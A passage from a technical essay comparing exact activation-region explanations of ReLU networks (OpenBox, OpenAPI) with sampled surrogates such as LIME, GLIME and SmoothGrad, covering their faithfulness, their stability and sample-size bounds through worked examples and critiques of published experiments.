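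Rounding also weakens OpenAPI's guarantee, because the probability of 1 in its proof applies only to exact arithmetic. On a computer, d + 2 equations almost never agree to the last digit, so a program has to accept small disagreements. If the tolerance is too loose, the program may return a wrong map when two neighbouring regions have similar slopes, and if it is too tight, the program will reject correct maps and keep shrinking the cube until rounding errors dominate.

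Within these limits, OpenAPI shows that random sampling can give an exact explanation. Like LIME, it perturbs an input at random, queries the model and fits a linear function. When the function does not fit, least squares spreads the error over all the samples and returns a compromise, whereas OpenAPI discards the samples and tries a smaller neighbourhood. A user of a Gaussian surrogate can apply the same test to a logit or log-ratio. If the fit uses more than d + 1 samples and its error is well above rounding level, the samples come from more than one region. Drawing more samples at the same width will not remove that error, because the surrogate then converges to the average over regions.

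## Which is more faithful

At x = 0.9, the region map of f is the line y = x, which matches both the network's output of 0.90 and its slope of 1. The Gaussian surrogate of width 0.5 has a value of 0.60 and a slope of 0.12 there, so the region map is clearly better in point faithfulness.

Over the neighbourhood, however, the surrogate is more faithful. On samples from the same Gaussian, its mean squared error is about 0.08, compared with about 0.36 for the region map. Nearly all of the region map's error comes from samples above 1, where the map keeps rising but the network's output falls.

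| Width σ | Surrogate's error at 0.9 | Region map's mean squared error | Surrogate's mean squared error | Surrogate's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 8.30 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The last column gives R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. At width 0.5 it is only about 0.05, because a flat line at the average output of 0.60 would do almost as well (an error of 0.083, against 0.080 for the surrogate). The surrogate is the best straight-line fit over this neighbourhood, but no straight line describes f well there. A higher R² does not guarantee that the surrogate is accurate at the input. At width 2, R² rises to 0.38, but the surrogate's value at the input is wrong by more than 1.

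### Why the surrogate wins over its own neighbourhood

The surrogate is fitted by least squares, so it has the smallest mean squared error over the neighbourhood of any affine function. The region map is also affine, so its error there is at least as large as the surrogate's. This holds for every network, input and neighbourhood width.

We can also work out by how much the region map loses. Least squares leaves errors that average to 0 and are uncorrelated with the inputs, so for any affine explanation

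error = surrogate's error + (difference in value at x)² + σ²·‖difference in weights‖²

For the region map at width 0.5, this is 0.080 + 0.090 (from the gap in value) + 0.192 (from the gap in slope), or about 0.36.

The guarantee assumes unlimited samples and no penalty. A line fitted to only two samples, 1.4 and 1.5, is y = 2 − x, and its error over the whole neighbourhood is about 0.64, well above the region map's. The guarantee also covers only the neighbourhood used for the fit. Over a neighbourhood of width 0.05, the surrogate fitted at width 2 has an error of about 1.15, compared with 0.00006 for the region map. The guarantee does not cover LIME's default explanations of tabular data, because a function of bins is not affine in the original features.

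Advocates of the region map can also fairly object to the comparison. If they report the map with its conditions, 0 < x ≤ 1, they make no claim about inputs outside that interval. At width 0.5, the map has no error on the roughly 54% of samples that meet the conditions, and it does not apply to the other 46%. OpenBox's full table of maps would cover those too, with no error, but it is not a single list of weights.

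### Scoring changes instead of values

Many users care less about the output itself than about how it would change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure for this purpose, which they call infidelity. For a list of weights w and a random perturbation I, it is

infidelity = E[(I·w − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I·w is the change in output that the weights predict when the input moves from x − I to x, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Neither term includes the surrogate's intercept, so a surrogate is not penalized for having the wrong value at x.

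With Gaussian perturbations of width 0.5, the region map of f has an infidelity of 0.36 at x = 0.9, the same as its mean squared error. The surrogate's slope has an infidelity of 0.17, the lowest of any slope, because a Gaussian surrogate's slope minimises infidelity under centred Gaussian noise. Shifting the surrogate to pass through (0.9, 0.9), while keeping its slope of 0.12, makes it match the network at the input. Its mean squared error is then 0.17, still less than half of the region map's. The surrogate's wrong value at the input is therefore a minor problem, and the main disagreement between the two explanations is about the slope.

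Yeh and colleagues also derive the best weights for any distribution of perturbations. With one feature, the best weight is an average of the slopes between x − I and x, with each slope counted in proportion to I². Suppose x is equally likely to move down or up by 0.5, and the average slopes over those two steps are +1 and −0.6. The best weight is then 0.2. If the upward step is 1 instead, its average slope is −0.8 and counts four times as much as the downward step's, so the best weight is −0.44.

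If the perturbations change one feature at a time and shrink towards 0, the best weights approach the gradient, which is the region map. Infidelity thus favours neither explanation until someone chooses the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues leave that choice to the user and ask only that the perturbations be meaningful. For a user who wants to know what happens if x falls to 0.4, the region map is perfect, but it is badly wrong about a rise to 1.9. (Yeh and colleagues also find that smoothing an explanation can lower its infidelity, which bears on whether averaging is a defect.)

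### OpenBox against LIME

Chu and colleagues ran two tests on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale photographs of clothing. One network separated coats from pullovers, as in the earlier examples, and another of the same size separated ankle boots from bags. LIME was too slow to explain every test image within 24 hours, so they sampled 600 test images for each pair of classes.

The prediction test compared the network's probability for each image with the probabilities from OpenBox and LIME's linear model. OpenBox matched the network on every image. LIME was somewhat off on boots and bags and, in the paper's words, "dramatically different" on coats and pullovers.

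OpenBox could not have failed this test because it computes the network's own logits and puts them through softmax, so any mismatch would have been a programming error. LIME, however, was fitting a linear function to a bounded probability. A fairer test would have fitted LIME to the logit as well.

The test also provides little information about activation regions. OpenBox found 78 of them for boots and bags but only 23 for coats and pullovers, and LIME did worse on the pair with fewer. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the second pair being harder to tell apart, which makes the decision boundary more complicated. Most of the probabilities for boots and bags were close to 0 or 1, which may be another, simpler reason, because even a crude model can come close to outputs that hardly vary.

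The second test is more informative because either method could have done better. Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest weights in each explanation to 0, ran the network on the altered image, and recorded how much the probability changed and how many images changed class. If an explanation identifies the pixels that matter, altering a few of them should have a large effect. On average, altering OpenBox's pixels changed the probability more, and changed more labels, than altering LIME's, for both pairs of classes and at every number of altered pixels.

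However, they ran this test only on the networks they had trained with a penalty for sparse, non-negative weights. These networks were almost linear. One region held nearly all the coats and pullovers, and for boots and bags one region held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images. A surrogate that averages over regions therefore has little to average in these networks. Perturbed images can fall outside a region that holds the training images, but a Gaussian surrogate fitted to the logit would probably still have returned much the same weights as OpenBox.

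LIME's poor result therefore needs another explanation. Chu and colleagues attribute it to fitting LIME to probabilities, which barely respond to small changes in the input when they are close to 0 or 1. At a logit of 10, for example, the probability is 0.99995, and a pixel with a weight of 2 in the logit has a slope of only 0.00009 in the probability. With two classes, all the slopes shrink by the same factor, so their order should stay the same, but a penalty or a few samples near the decision boundary can easily outweigh differences that small. Consistent with this, OpenBox's lead was larger on boots and bags, where the probabilities were more extreme.

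So the pixel test is decent evidence against fitting LIME to saturated probabilities, but weak evidence about whether the map of one region is more faithful than an average over many regions.

### OpenAPI and the question of ground truth

Cong and colleagues avoided some of these weaknesses. They used the much larger networks for classifying clothing and digit images described in the previous section, and decision trees with a linear classifier in each leaf. For each data set, they explained the predictions for 1,000 test images.

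In one experiment, LIME was refitted to OpenAPI's log-ratios instead of probabilities, once with plain linear regression and once with ridge regression. Each version's weights were then compared with those of the true region map by summing the absolute differences over all pixels, for perturbations of size 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸.

The ridge version was far from the true weights throughout, and when the perturbations were small, it returned a constant function. The formula for the ridge penalty in the section on widths explains why. The penalty used there (λ = 0.0002) shrinks each weight to a third of its true value when the Gaussian noise has width 0.01, and to 0.005% when the width is 0.0001. The plain version did much better, and its error rose only when the perturbations were large enough to reach other regions or so small that rounding error dominated.

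Someone with only query access can get close to the region map by fitting the right output, dropping the penalty and choosing a suitable perturbation size, so sampling was not the main obstacle. Choosing the perturbation size is the hard step, and OpenAPI's shrinking cube is one way to do it.

However, the experiment's choice of ground truth determines which method counts as more faithful. Cong and colleagues use the region map as the ground truth, so a method can score well only by reproducing it. At x = 0.9, a perfectly estimated Gaussian surrogate of width 0.5 would have an error of 0.88, and more samples would not reduce it. If the ground truth were instead the average slope over the neighbourhood, the region map would have the same error.

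A pixel test has no such bias, since the network determines the result. Cong and colleagues ranked the pixels by the absolute size of their weights and altered up to 200 of them, one at a time. They set a pixel to 0 if its weight supported the predicted class and to 1 if its weight opposed it. They recorded the change in the probability of that class and the number of images whose label changed.

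OpenAPI usually did best. Standard LIME did worse than most of the methods that use gradients. Saliency maps are also built from gradients at the input, but they came last because Cong and colleagues used them without signs. Every pixel then appears to support the class, so the test sets to 0 even the pixels it should have set to 1. OpenAPI and saliency maps draw on much the same derivatives but ranked at opposite ends, so how one turns weights into alterations evidently matters as much as the weights.

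OpenAPI's success is surprising because exactness inside a region cannot explain it. The altered images were far outside the region whose map was used to choose the pixels. If the altered pixels change by 0.5 on average, an image with 200 of them ends up about 7 units from the original, but OpenAPI had to shrink its cube to an edge of one or two thousandths before all its samples shared a region map. The weights must have stayed informative well beyond the region, perhaps because regions near an image tend to have similar maps.

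This is the best evidence for the region map in either paper, but it has two gaps. First, Cong and colleagues did not test a Gaussian surrogate, or even their own plain version of LIME, so the experiment doesn't show how an average over nearby regions would have done. The closest method they tested was integrated gradients, which did worse than gradient × input. They attribute this to the gradients it takes from unrelated images. But most of the line along which it averages lies far from the input, so the result does not carry over to an average around the input. Second, a photograph with 200 black or white pixels resembles nothing in the training data, so what a network does with it may have little to do with how it classifies ordinary images.

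### The type of perturbation decides the winner

Pixel tests replace features with fixed values, while other tests add a little noise, and this choice can reverse the result. For the network g from the earlier sections, the region map at the input (2, 1) gives x₁ a weight of 2 and x₂ a weight of 4. If we add a little noise to one feature, x₁ matters less, as the region map indicates. If we instead set one feature to 0, x₂ matters less, because removing x₂ changes the output from 3 to 1, while removing x₁ changes it from 3 to 7. If the test is to identify the less important feature, the region map therefore passes with noise and fails with zeroing, and occlusion does the opposite.

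Han and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two real data sets. The first task was to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, such as health spending and infant mortality. The second was to predict from 24 features whether applicants for a credit line secured on their home would pay on time. For each task, they trained a linear model and three networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight neurons each.

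They explained the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test inputs with seven methods. For each explanation, they took the features with the smallest weights and either set them to 0 or added Gaussian noise to them. If the explanation is good, these changes should have little effect on the output. They also ran the test on the features with the largest weights, where the changes should have a large effect.

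LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when Han and colleagues set features to 0, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added noise. The pattern held for both data sets, all the networks and both versions of the test. Han and colleagues present it as an illustration of their no-free-lunch theorem, and they warn that the choice of perturbations for an evaluation determines which method does best.

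For choosing between a region map and a surrogate, it is more informative to see which methods won on the same test than how they ranked. The plain gradient and gradient × input both use the region map's weights, yet the plain gradient won with noise and gradient × input won with removal. Much of the difference therefore comes from whether a method reports slopes or contributions, and multiplying by the input converts slopes into contributions. SmoothGrad averages over regions and the plain gradient does not, yet both won with noise. The experiment thus separates questions about slopes from questions about contributions, but it does not show whether averaging helps answer either.

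Han and colleagues' results are limited evidence on this question. The main results come from the life-expectancy networks, which use the smooth activation tanh and so have no activation regions. Only the credit networks use ReLU, and they may have been close to linear, since their test accuracy was 75% and logistic regression reached 74%. Different explanations of a nearly linear network tend to agree once they are on the same scale. Han and colleagues had also rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so "removing" a feature meant giving it the lowest value in the data. For health spending, this is a substantial change for a high-spending country but almost none for a low-spending one.

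### Faithful to the network, not to the world

All of these measures compare an explanation with the network. People often also want to learn about the world, such as what drives medical costs, and they may assume they can do so from a faithful explanation of an accurate network. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tests this assumption with global surrogates, each a single linear model of a network over a whole data set. It measures fidelity as the R² between the surrogate's outputs and the network's.

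On a data set of medical insurance costs, a ReLU network predicted the costs with an R² of 0.87, and an ordinary linear regression reached 0.78. The surrogate agreed closely with the network, with a fidelity of 0.92, but when Eshbaugh used it to predict the actual costs, its R² was only 0.67. The regression fitted directly to the data therefore gave a better linear account of medical costs than the surrogate did.

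The surrogate unsurprisingly did worse than linear regression, which finds the best linear predictor of the costs for the data it is fitted to. The region map did worse than the Gaussian surrogate for the same reason, except that the Gaussian surrogate was fitted to the network's outputs rather than the costs.

The size of the 0.11 gap between the two linear models is odd, however. If both were exact least-squares fits to the data used for scoring, the gap would have to come from network errors that are linear in the features. A single linear correction would then raise the share of cost variance the network explains from 0.87 to 0.98, and training should have found that correction. The gap seems more likely to come from an imperfectly fitted surrogate or a difference between training and test data. The general point holds whatever the size of the gap, because a surrogate copies the network's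 mistakes as well as its successes.

Eshbaugh found something similar with California house prices. He trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on the rest. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network within the training range, but better than the network among the top 10% of incomes, because the network's own predictions had become poor there. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so it did not reflect this reversal.

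These surrogates cover whole data sets rather than local neighborhoods, but the criticism still applies to region maps, which reproduce the network exactly, including its errors. For someone debugging the network, an explanation should reproduce those errors.

### A low average error can hide a poor explanation

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) raise another criticism of fidelity when they ask whether a surrogate with a low average error tells the user much about the one prediction in question. Their features are conditions, such as "income of at least 65,000", coded as +1 if they hold and −1 if they do not. They define the neighbourhood by flipping each feature at random with the same probability, and their fidelity error is a quarter of the mean squared error over that neighbourhood.

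They contrast this with relevance error, which is the average difference, on the same squared scale, between the network's output for the explained input and its outputs for inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, an explanation of an approved loan might use two conditions, a high income and a low debt ratio, and so treat all applicants who meet both as equivalent. If the network would refuse 2% of them, the relevance error is 0.02.

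Computing the best explanation by this standard is intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise fidelity error under two constraints. The explanation may use at most k features, and it must be anchored, meaning that it reproduces the network's output at the explained input. They prove that the relevance error is then at most a fixed multiple of the fidelity error. In their main setting, with k = 5 and a flip probability of 0.27, the multiple is 4.79. The bound holds because at least one sample in 4.79 agrees with the input on every feature the explanation uses, and an anchored explanation gives all of these samples the same output as the input. Any of them to which the network gives a different output therefore adds to the fidelity error.

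They compared their method with LIME on ReLU networks for 16 data sets, explaining ten predictions for each. LIME failed to reproduce the network's output at the explained input in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, it was off by more than 1, which, with labels of −1 and +1, normally means it favoured the wrong class.

LIME nevertheless often had the lower fidelity error, as expected of a method with fewer constraints. On the Nomao data set, its fidelity error was 0.190, compared with 0.227 for the anchored explanations, but its relevance error was 0.405, compared with 0.225. LIME had the higher relevance error on 15 of the 16 data sets and tied on the other. On the four data sets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples, LIME had a higher relevance error even with 100,000 samples than the anchored explanations had with 100.

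They attribute this to the missing anchor, but that cannot be the direct cause. Adding a constant to a surrogate can make it match the network at the input without changing which inputs the surrogate treats as equivalent, so the relevance error stays the same. The difference must come from the choice of features or their relative weights. An anchored fit has to account for inputs that resemble the explained one, which probably leads it to favour features that matter there, whereas LIME can accept errors near the input in exchange for accuracy elsewhere.

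A region map matches the network's output without any such constraint, but only if it keeps all its weights. If it were cut down to five features, it too would need an adjusted constant. Koriche and colleagues did not include a five-feature region map, so it is unknown whether the map's five largest weights would pick out more relevant features than LIME does.

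## Which is more stable

The region map of f at x = 0.9 gives a slope of +1 every time it is computed, while the slope of a Gaussian surrogate fitted there varies slightly with the samples drawn. The region map therefore has better seed stability. But when the input moves from 0.9 to 1.1, the region map's slope jumps from +1 to −1, whereas the surrogate's slope at σ = 0.5 only falls from +0.12 to −0.17, so the surrogate has better input stability over this step.

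Papers on explanation methods do not always use "stability" for the same property. *ABLE* (2025) combines two properties in its definition, robustness to minor input noise and robustness to a new sampling seed. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the word for a third, how little a surrogate's error varies.

The table below shows them separately for f. The last column gives the standard deviation, across seeds, of the slope of a least-squares fit to 100 samples.

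| Explanation | Slope at 0.9 | Slope at 1.1 | Change | Spread across seeds at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region map | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Surrogate, σ = 0.05 | +0.95 | −0.95 | 1.91 | 0.04 |
| Surrogate, σ = 0.5 | +0.12 | −0.17 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Surrogate, σ = 2 | −0.29 | −0.33 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Which explanation is more stable to input changes depends on which two inputs are compared. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the region map does not change, while the surrogate's slope at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.37 to 0.12.

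### The same input with new seeds

An explanation can be stable even if it relies on random sampling. OpenAPI draws random points but returns the region map for every seed, apart from rounding errors. A least-squares surrogate is also stable if all its samples lie in one region, because every seed recovers the same affine function. The seed affects the surrogate when no affine function fits all the samples, because the best fit then depends on which samples are drawn.

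Barua and colleagues measured seed stability on networks with three hidden layers. They explained 15 test inputs from each data set with 50 different seeds, using LIME, their exact method Re3, and SHAP, a group of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP. They compared the feature rankings by Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) and counted how often the top feature changed. The last column below is from a separate test, which averaged each method's results over the test set and compared LIME's ranking with the exact one.

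| Data | LIME, correlation across seeds | SHAP, correlation across seeds | LIME, top-feature changes | SHAP, top-feature changes | Averaged LIME against averaged exact ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.68 | 0.94 | 302 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Wheat seeds | 0.67 | 0.92 | 276 | 84 | 0.92 |
| Phone motion sensors | 0.67 | 0.81 | 233 | 108 | 0.77 |
| Health survey (diabetes) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 390 | 160 | 0.84 |
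| Spam emails | 0.09 | 0.51 | 648 | 419 | 0.48 |

Re3 scored 1.00 with no changes on every data set because it has no randomness. LIME produced 750 explanations per data set, from 50 seeds on each of 15 inputs, and its top feature changed 648 times on the spam data.

Rankings can make an explanation look less stable than its weights are. On the iris data, the size of LIME's weights varied by about 7% of their mean, slightly less than SHAP's, but LIME's top feature changed five times as often as SHAP's. This can happen when the leading features have similar weights. If two features have weights of 0.50 and 0.48, and each varies independently by 7%, they swap places in about a third of runs. LIME's weights also varied less than SHAP's on the three largest data sets.

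A stability score can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the explanations. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) tested LIME's explanations of a random forest that predicts which employees will leave. They scored 0.745 on an index that gives more weight to top-ranked features, but 0.290 on one that weights all features equally.

The correlation of 0.09 on the spam data is lower than we would expect from sampling noise alone. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples and four equally full bins, the standard error of a coefficient is at most about 0.016 when the model's output is a probability. It is somewhat larger when most of the data fall in one bin, as they do for rare words. But in LIME's averaged results for this network, the five strongest features exceeded the five weakest by 0.097, so most seeds should at least have separated these two groups. Fewer samples could explain the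 low correlation, as could ties among features that LIME's selection step dropped.

Averaging over a test set removes much of the seed noise. On the spam data, LIME's averaged ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the exact one, far higher than the correlation between LIME runs with different seeds on single emails. Across all the data sets and network depths, the correlation with the exact ranking ranged from 0.48 to 1.00. The perfect score on iris could be chance, because iris has only four features and one in 24 random orderings would match exactly. The remaining disagreement may not be LIME's error, since LIME's default compares bins while Re3 multiplies slopes by feature values.

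### GLIME's account of the cause

Tan and colleagues studied LIME's instability on photographs. They ran each explanation with ten seeds and used the Jaccard index to compare the sets of 20 highest-scoring patches. The index is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. At a kernel width of 0.25, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared only about 11 of their 20 patches.

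They attribute the instability to tiny sample weights. A copy that lacks k patches has weight exp(−k/w²), where w is the kernel width. At w = 0.25, each additional missing patch divides the weight by about nine million. If a picture has 20 patches, a typical copy lacks ten, and the closest of 1,000 random copies usually lack three or four. Those few copies outweigh all the other altered copies combined, and a new seed replaces them with different ones. The total weight is also so small that the ridge penalty dominates the fit.

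Their experiments suggest that the weights harm LIME's stability more than the penalty does. At small widths, LIME became clearly more stable when they removed the weights, but only slightly more stable when they removed the penalty. Even without a penalty, the handful of copies with significant weight are too few to determine the coefficients of 20 patches.

GLIME addresses this by building the weights into the sampling. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/w²)) and gives every copy a weight of 1. With unlimited samples, it gives the same explanation as LIME. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise instead of removing patches, which makes it close to the Gaussian surrogate. Tan and colleagues report that both versions were stable with 200 to 400 samples at the width where LIME was unstable.

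GLIME-Binomial's stability at that width may be meaningless. The method removes each patch with a probability of about one in nine million, so the chance that any of 400 copies of a 20-patch picture lacks a patch is about one in 1,100. Nearly every run would fit a model to 400 identical pictures, which contain no information about which patches matter, and all the patches would tie. A program that breaks ties by position would return the same 20 patches for every seed. At w = 0.5, about 30% of copies lack at least one patch, so the method can compare pictures with and without particular patches.

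GLIME's explanations can still be informative. Tan and colleagues asked ten people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well explanations helped them understand a model's mistakes. GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33.

The GLIME paper also derives sample sizes that guarantee an accurate explanation. With d patches, the size grows in proportion to d⁹·2^(8d)·e^(8/w²) for LIME and d⁵·e^(4/w²) for GLIME-Binomial. These sizes are sufficient, but the paper does not show that smaller ones would fail, so they do not prove its conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples. Both are also impractically large, since at w = 0.25 the factor e^(4/w²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷.

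LIME's default distance for images does not produce such tiny weights (see the section on widths), so the diagnosis may not apply to its default settings. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) found LIME much more stable than Tan and colleagues did. Across ten runs on each of 100 images, the rankings of the ten strongest patches had an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two variants that change how LIME fills the hidden patches scored 0.852 and 0.723. This test was easier than Tan and colleagues' test in one respect, because it left out the weak patches, whose order is mostly noise.

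Both tests measured only the effect of new samples. If the division into patches also changed between runs, the coefficients would refer to different parts of the image, so *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) keeps the division fixed when it measures the correlation between repeated LIME explanations.

If Barua and colleagues used LIME's default settings for tabular data, tiny weights cannot explain the instability they found, because no sample's weight falls below about 0.41. Building these weights into the sampling would therefore change little. More samples would reduce the instability, as would a surrogate that fits them better.

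### How many samples are enough

In the running example at σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the surrogate's slope across seeds is about 0.92/√n for n samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. With 100 samples the standard deviation is 0.09, about three quarters of the slope of 0.12, and about 9% of seeds give a negative slope. With 1,000 samples it is 0.03, and a negative slope is very unlikely.

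Agarwal and colleagues derived general sample sizes for both ways of computing the average gradient. Let G be the largest norm of the network's gradient, ε the error a user will accept and δ the acceptable probability of a larger error. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients directly, it is enough that

n ≥ C·(G/ε)²·ln(d/δ)

where d is the number of features and C is a constant that they do not specify. The number of features hardly matters because it appears only inside a logarithm. The width does not appear at all, because an average of bounded gradients converges at a similar rate wherever the samples fall.

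For the Gaussian surrogate, which sees only outputs, they assume that these lie between −1 and 1. The sufficient number is then

n ≥ C·d·ln(d/δ) / m²

where m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ², and ‖x‖ is the input's distance from the origin.

This bound is very pessimistic for narrow neighbourhoods. At x = 0.9 with a small ε, the second term is the smallest, so reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the required number of samples by a million. For f, the same reduction makes the slope more stable, because nearly all the samples lie on one line. The bound places no limit on the network's slope, so it must also hold for functions that oscillate at very small scales. The dependence on ‖x‖ is an artefact of the proof, which fits a line without an intercept. With an intercept, moving the origin does not change the slopes.

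Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer samples in their experiments than their theory suggests. The close agreement after about 100 samples, mentioned earlier, was at σ = 1 on networks with 2 to 15 input features and two hidden layers of ten neurons. Smaller values of σ needed fewer samples, the opposite of what the bound predicts. They suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis.

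A hundred samples are not always enough, though. An ordinary least-squares fit to an image of 784 pixels needs at least 785 samples to have a unique solution. Even with a single feature, f needs more than 100 samples at σ = 0.5, because no line fits it well there and the average slope is close to 0.

### What happens at a boundary

The region map is constant inside a region, so its input stability depends on how much it changes at the boundaries. Crossing one boundary normally switches one neuron, and the weights then change by

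c·∇z

where ∇z is the gradient of that neuron's z and c is how much the output rises when the neuron's own output rises by one. For f at x = 1, c is −2 and ∇z is 1, so the slope drops by 2.

In the network g, the second neuron switches on when x₂ rises above x₁. Its gradient is (−1, 1) and its output passes through weights of 4 and 2, so c is 8 and the map's weights change from (2, 4) to (−6, 12). Raising both features equally moves the input along the boundary, and the slope in that direction is 6 on either side. At every boundary, only the slope across it can jump, because the network is continuous and two affine functions that agree along a boundary must have the same slope in that direction.

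The number of regions does not determine how unstable the map is. The map jumps only slightly when an input crosses the boundary of a neuron with little influence on the output, so a network can have thousands of regions whose maps barely differ. But jumps can add up when a short step crosses many boundaries.

### A Lipschitz bound for the surrogate

The Gaussian surrogate never jumps. As the input moves, its neighbourhood moves with it, and the share of samples in each region changes gradually. Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a guarantee that the surrogate's weights are Lipschitz continuous with constant

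L = G/(2σ)

They describe this as the first proof that a variant of LIME is robust in this sense. The bound does not depend on the number of features. It grows as σ shrinks, as expected, since the surrogate then approaches the region map, for which no finite constant works.

However, the running example violates the stated bound. The slopes of f are +1, 0 and −1, so G = 1, and by the theorem, the surrogate's slope should change by at most 1 per unit of input at σ = 0.5. Between inputs 0.9 and 1.1, it changes by 0.295, or about 1.5 per unit.

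The error is a factor of 2 in the proof. The surrogate's weights at two inputs are averages of the same gradients under two Gaussian densities, p and q, whose centres are a distance h apart. Since no gradient is longer than G, the two averages differ by at most

G·∫|p(a) − q(a)| da

The integral is twice a quantity called the total variation distance, but the published proof treats the two as equal. The next step uses Pinsker's inequality, which shows that the total variation distance between these Gaussians is at most h/(2σ). The integral is therefore at most h/σ, and the correct result is

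L = G/σ

For f at σ = 0.5 this gives 2, which is above the observed 1.5.

The published constant holds for a function of one variable whose slope never changes sign. If all slopes lie between 0 and G, subtracting G/2 from each leaves the difference between two averages unchanged and makes every slope at most G/2 in absolute value. The factor of 2 matters when a network's slope is positive in some places and negative in others, as it is for f.

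G/σ is close to the best possible constant. Using the exact overlap of the two Gaussians instead of Pinsker's inequality lowers it to about 0.80·G/σ, or 1.6 for f at this width. The function −|x| reaches 0.80·G/σ at 0, where its slope changes from +1 to −1. The correction doubles the theorem's constant but does not change its main conclusion.

The theorem describes the surrogate with unlimited samples. At σ = 0.5, that surrogate's slope changes by 0.014 between x = 0.90 and x = 0.91. But if a user fits each explanation to 100 new samples, the two slopes will typically differ by about 0.13 from sampling noise alone. Using the same random perturbations for both inputs removes most of this noise.

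### Comparing an image with its nearest neighbour

The OpenBox paper tested input stability on pairs of similar images. For each test image in the sample, it found the nearest other image and computed the cosine similarity between the two explanations, which is 1 when their weights are proportional. OpenBox scored exactly 1 for about half the images, because both images in the pair lay in the same region. LIME scored lower throughout.

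The result is weaker evidence about region maps in general than it seems, because the networks were so small that neighbouring images often had the same map. LIME's low scores also include seed noise, since each explanation used new samples. The test did not include repeat runs of LIME on the same image, which would have shown how much of the difference came from changing the image.

Cong and colleagues repeated the test on their larger networks. OpenAPI's explanations were again the most consistent, but they did not always score 1. Among the gradient methods, integrated gradients was more consistent than saliency maps and gradient × input, which Cong and colleagues attribute to the smoothing effect of its averaging.

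OpenAPI's lead could have causes other than exactness. Gradient × input and integrated gradients multiply gradients by pixel values, so their explanations differ between two photographs even if the network applies the same map to both. OpenAPI explains a class by averaging that class's differences from all the other classes with equal weight. The gradient of a probability instead gives more weight to the classes to which the network assigns higher probabilities, and these can change from one photograph to the next. A fairer test would compute every explanation for the same output and leave out the multiplication by pixel values. It would also include a Gaussian surrogate, which neither experiment tested.

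When almost every image has its own region, as in some of the digit networks described earlier, consistency depends on how similar the maps of different regions are. Two similar images usually activate many of the same neurons, so their maps share many of the same paths through the network. OpenAPI's results suggest that this can keep explanations fairly consistent, but the definition of a region map does not guarantee it. Nearest neighbours in a test set are different photographs, often much further apart than the width of a region, so these tests do not show what happens when a single image changes slightly.

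### Tests with slight changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, studied small changes directly. For each input, they searched nearby points for the largest value of

(change in the explanation) / (change in the input)

The stability of an explanation can be measured by estimating a local Lipschitz constant, with higher values meaning less stable explanations. In one study on handwritten digits, all the methods tested were sensitive to small changes in the input, and LIME was the most sensitive. The study's conclusion was that methods which perturb the input were generally less stable than gradient-based methods.

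Gradients can also lack input stability, even when the prediction hardly changes. In one example, a slight change to a photograph of a dog produced an almost indistinguishable image and moved the network's probability for the breed from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency maps of the two versions were very different.

A ratio of this kind can exaggerate the instability of a sampled surrogate. For f at σ = 0.5, with 100 new samples per fit, two slopes typically differ by 0.13 even if the inputs are only 0.001 apart. The ratio is then about 130, although with unlimited samples the surrogate's slope never changes by more than about 1.5 per unit of input distance. Unless both fits use the same random perturbations, searching for the largest ratio partly selects for unlucky seeds. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point to LIME's reliance on a small number of patches as another cause of its instability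 on images.

Agarwal and colleagues gave their methods enough samples to reduce this noise. They moved each test input slightly in ten random directions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, and recorded the largest change in its explanation. The average of these changes approached 0 as the number of samples rose. SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 samples, sooner than the Gaussian surrogate and closer to 0. Both converge to the same weights, so the gap between them comes from how quickly they converge, not from a difference in their neighbourhoods. Neither result is a comparison of averaging with a region map, because these networks used a smooth activation function.

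The sharp corner of ReLU is one source of unstable gradients, but probably not the only one. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) found that replacing ReLU with a smoother version gives smoother explanations, although this also changes the network. But *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its stabilising method helped ReLU-based networks about as much as smooth ones. If jumps at region boundaries were the main problem, one would expect the ReLU networks to benefit more. A smooth network's gradient can also change a lot over a short distance.

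Explanations that use only the network's outputs can avoid the jumps without averaging. Occlusion, for example, gives x a weight of f(x) − f(0), which is 0.9 both at x = 0.9 and at x = 1.1. The slope of f jumps between those inputs, but the weight never changes by more than 1 per unit of input. More generally, *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a model's outputs usually change little between nearby inputs, then SHAP and several other methods usually give nearby inputs similar explanations.

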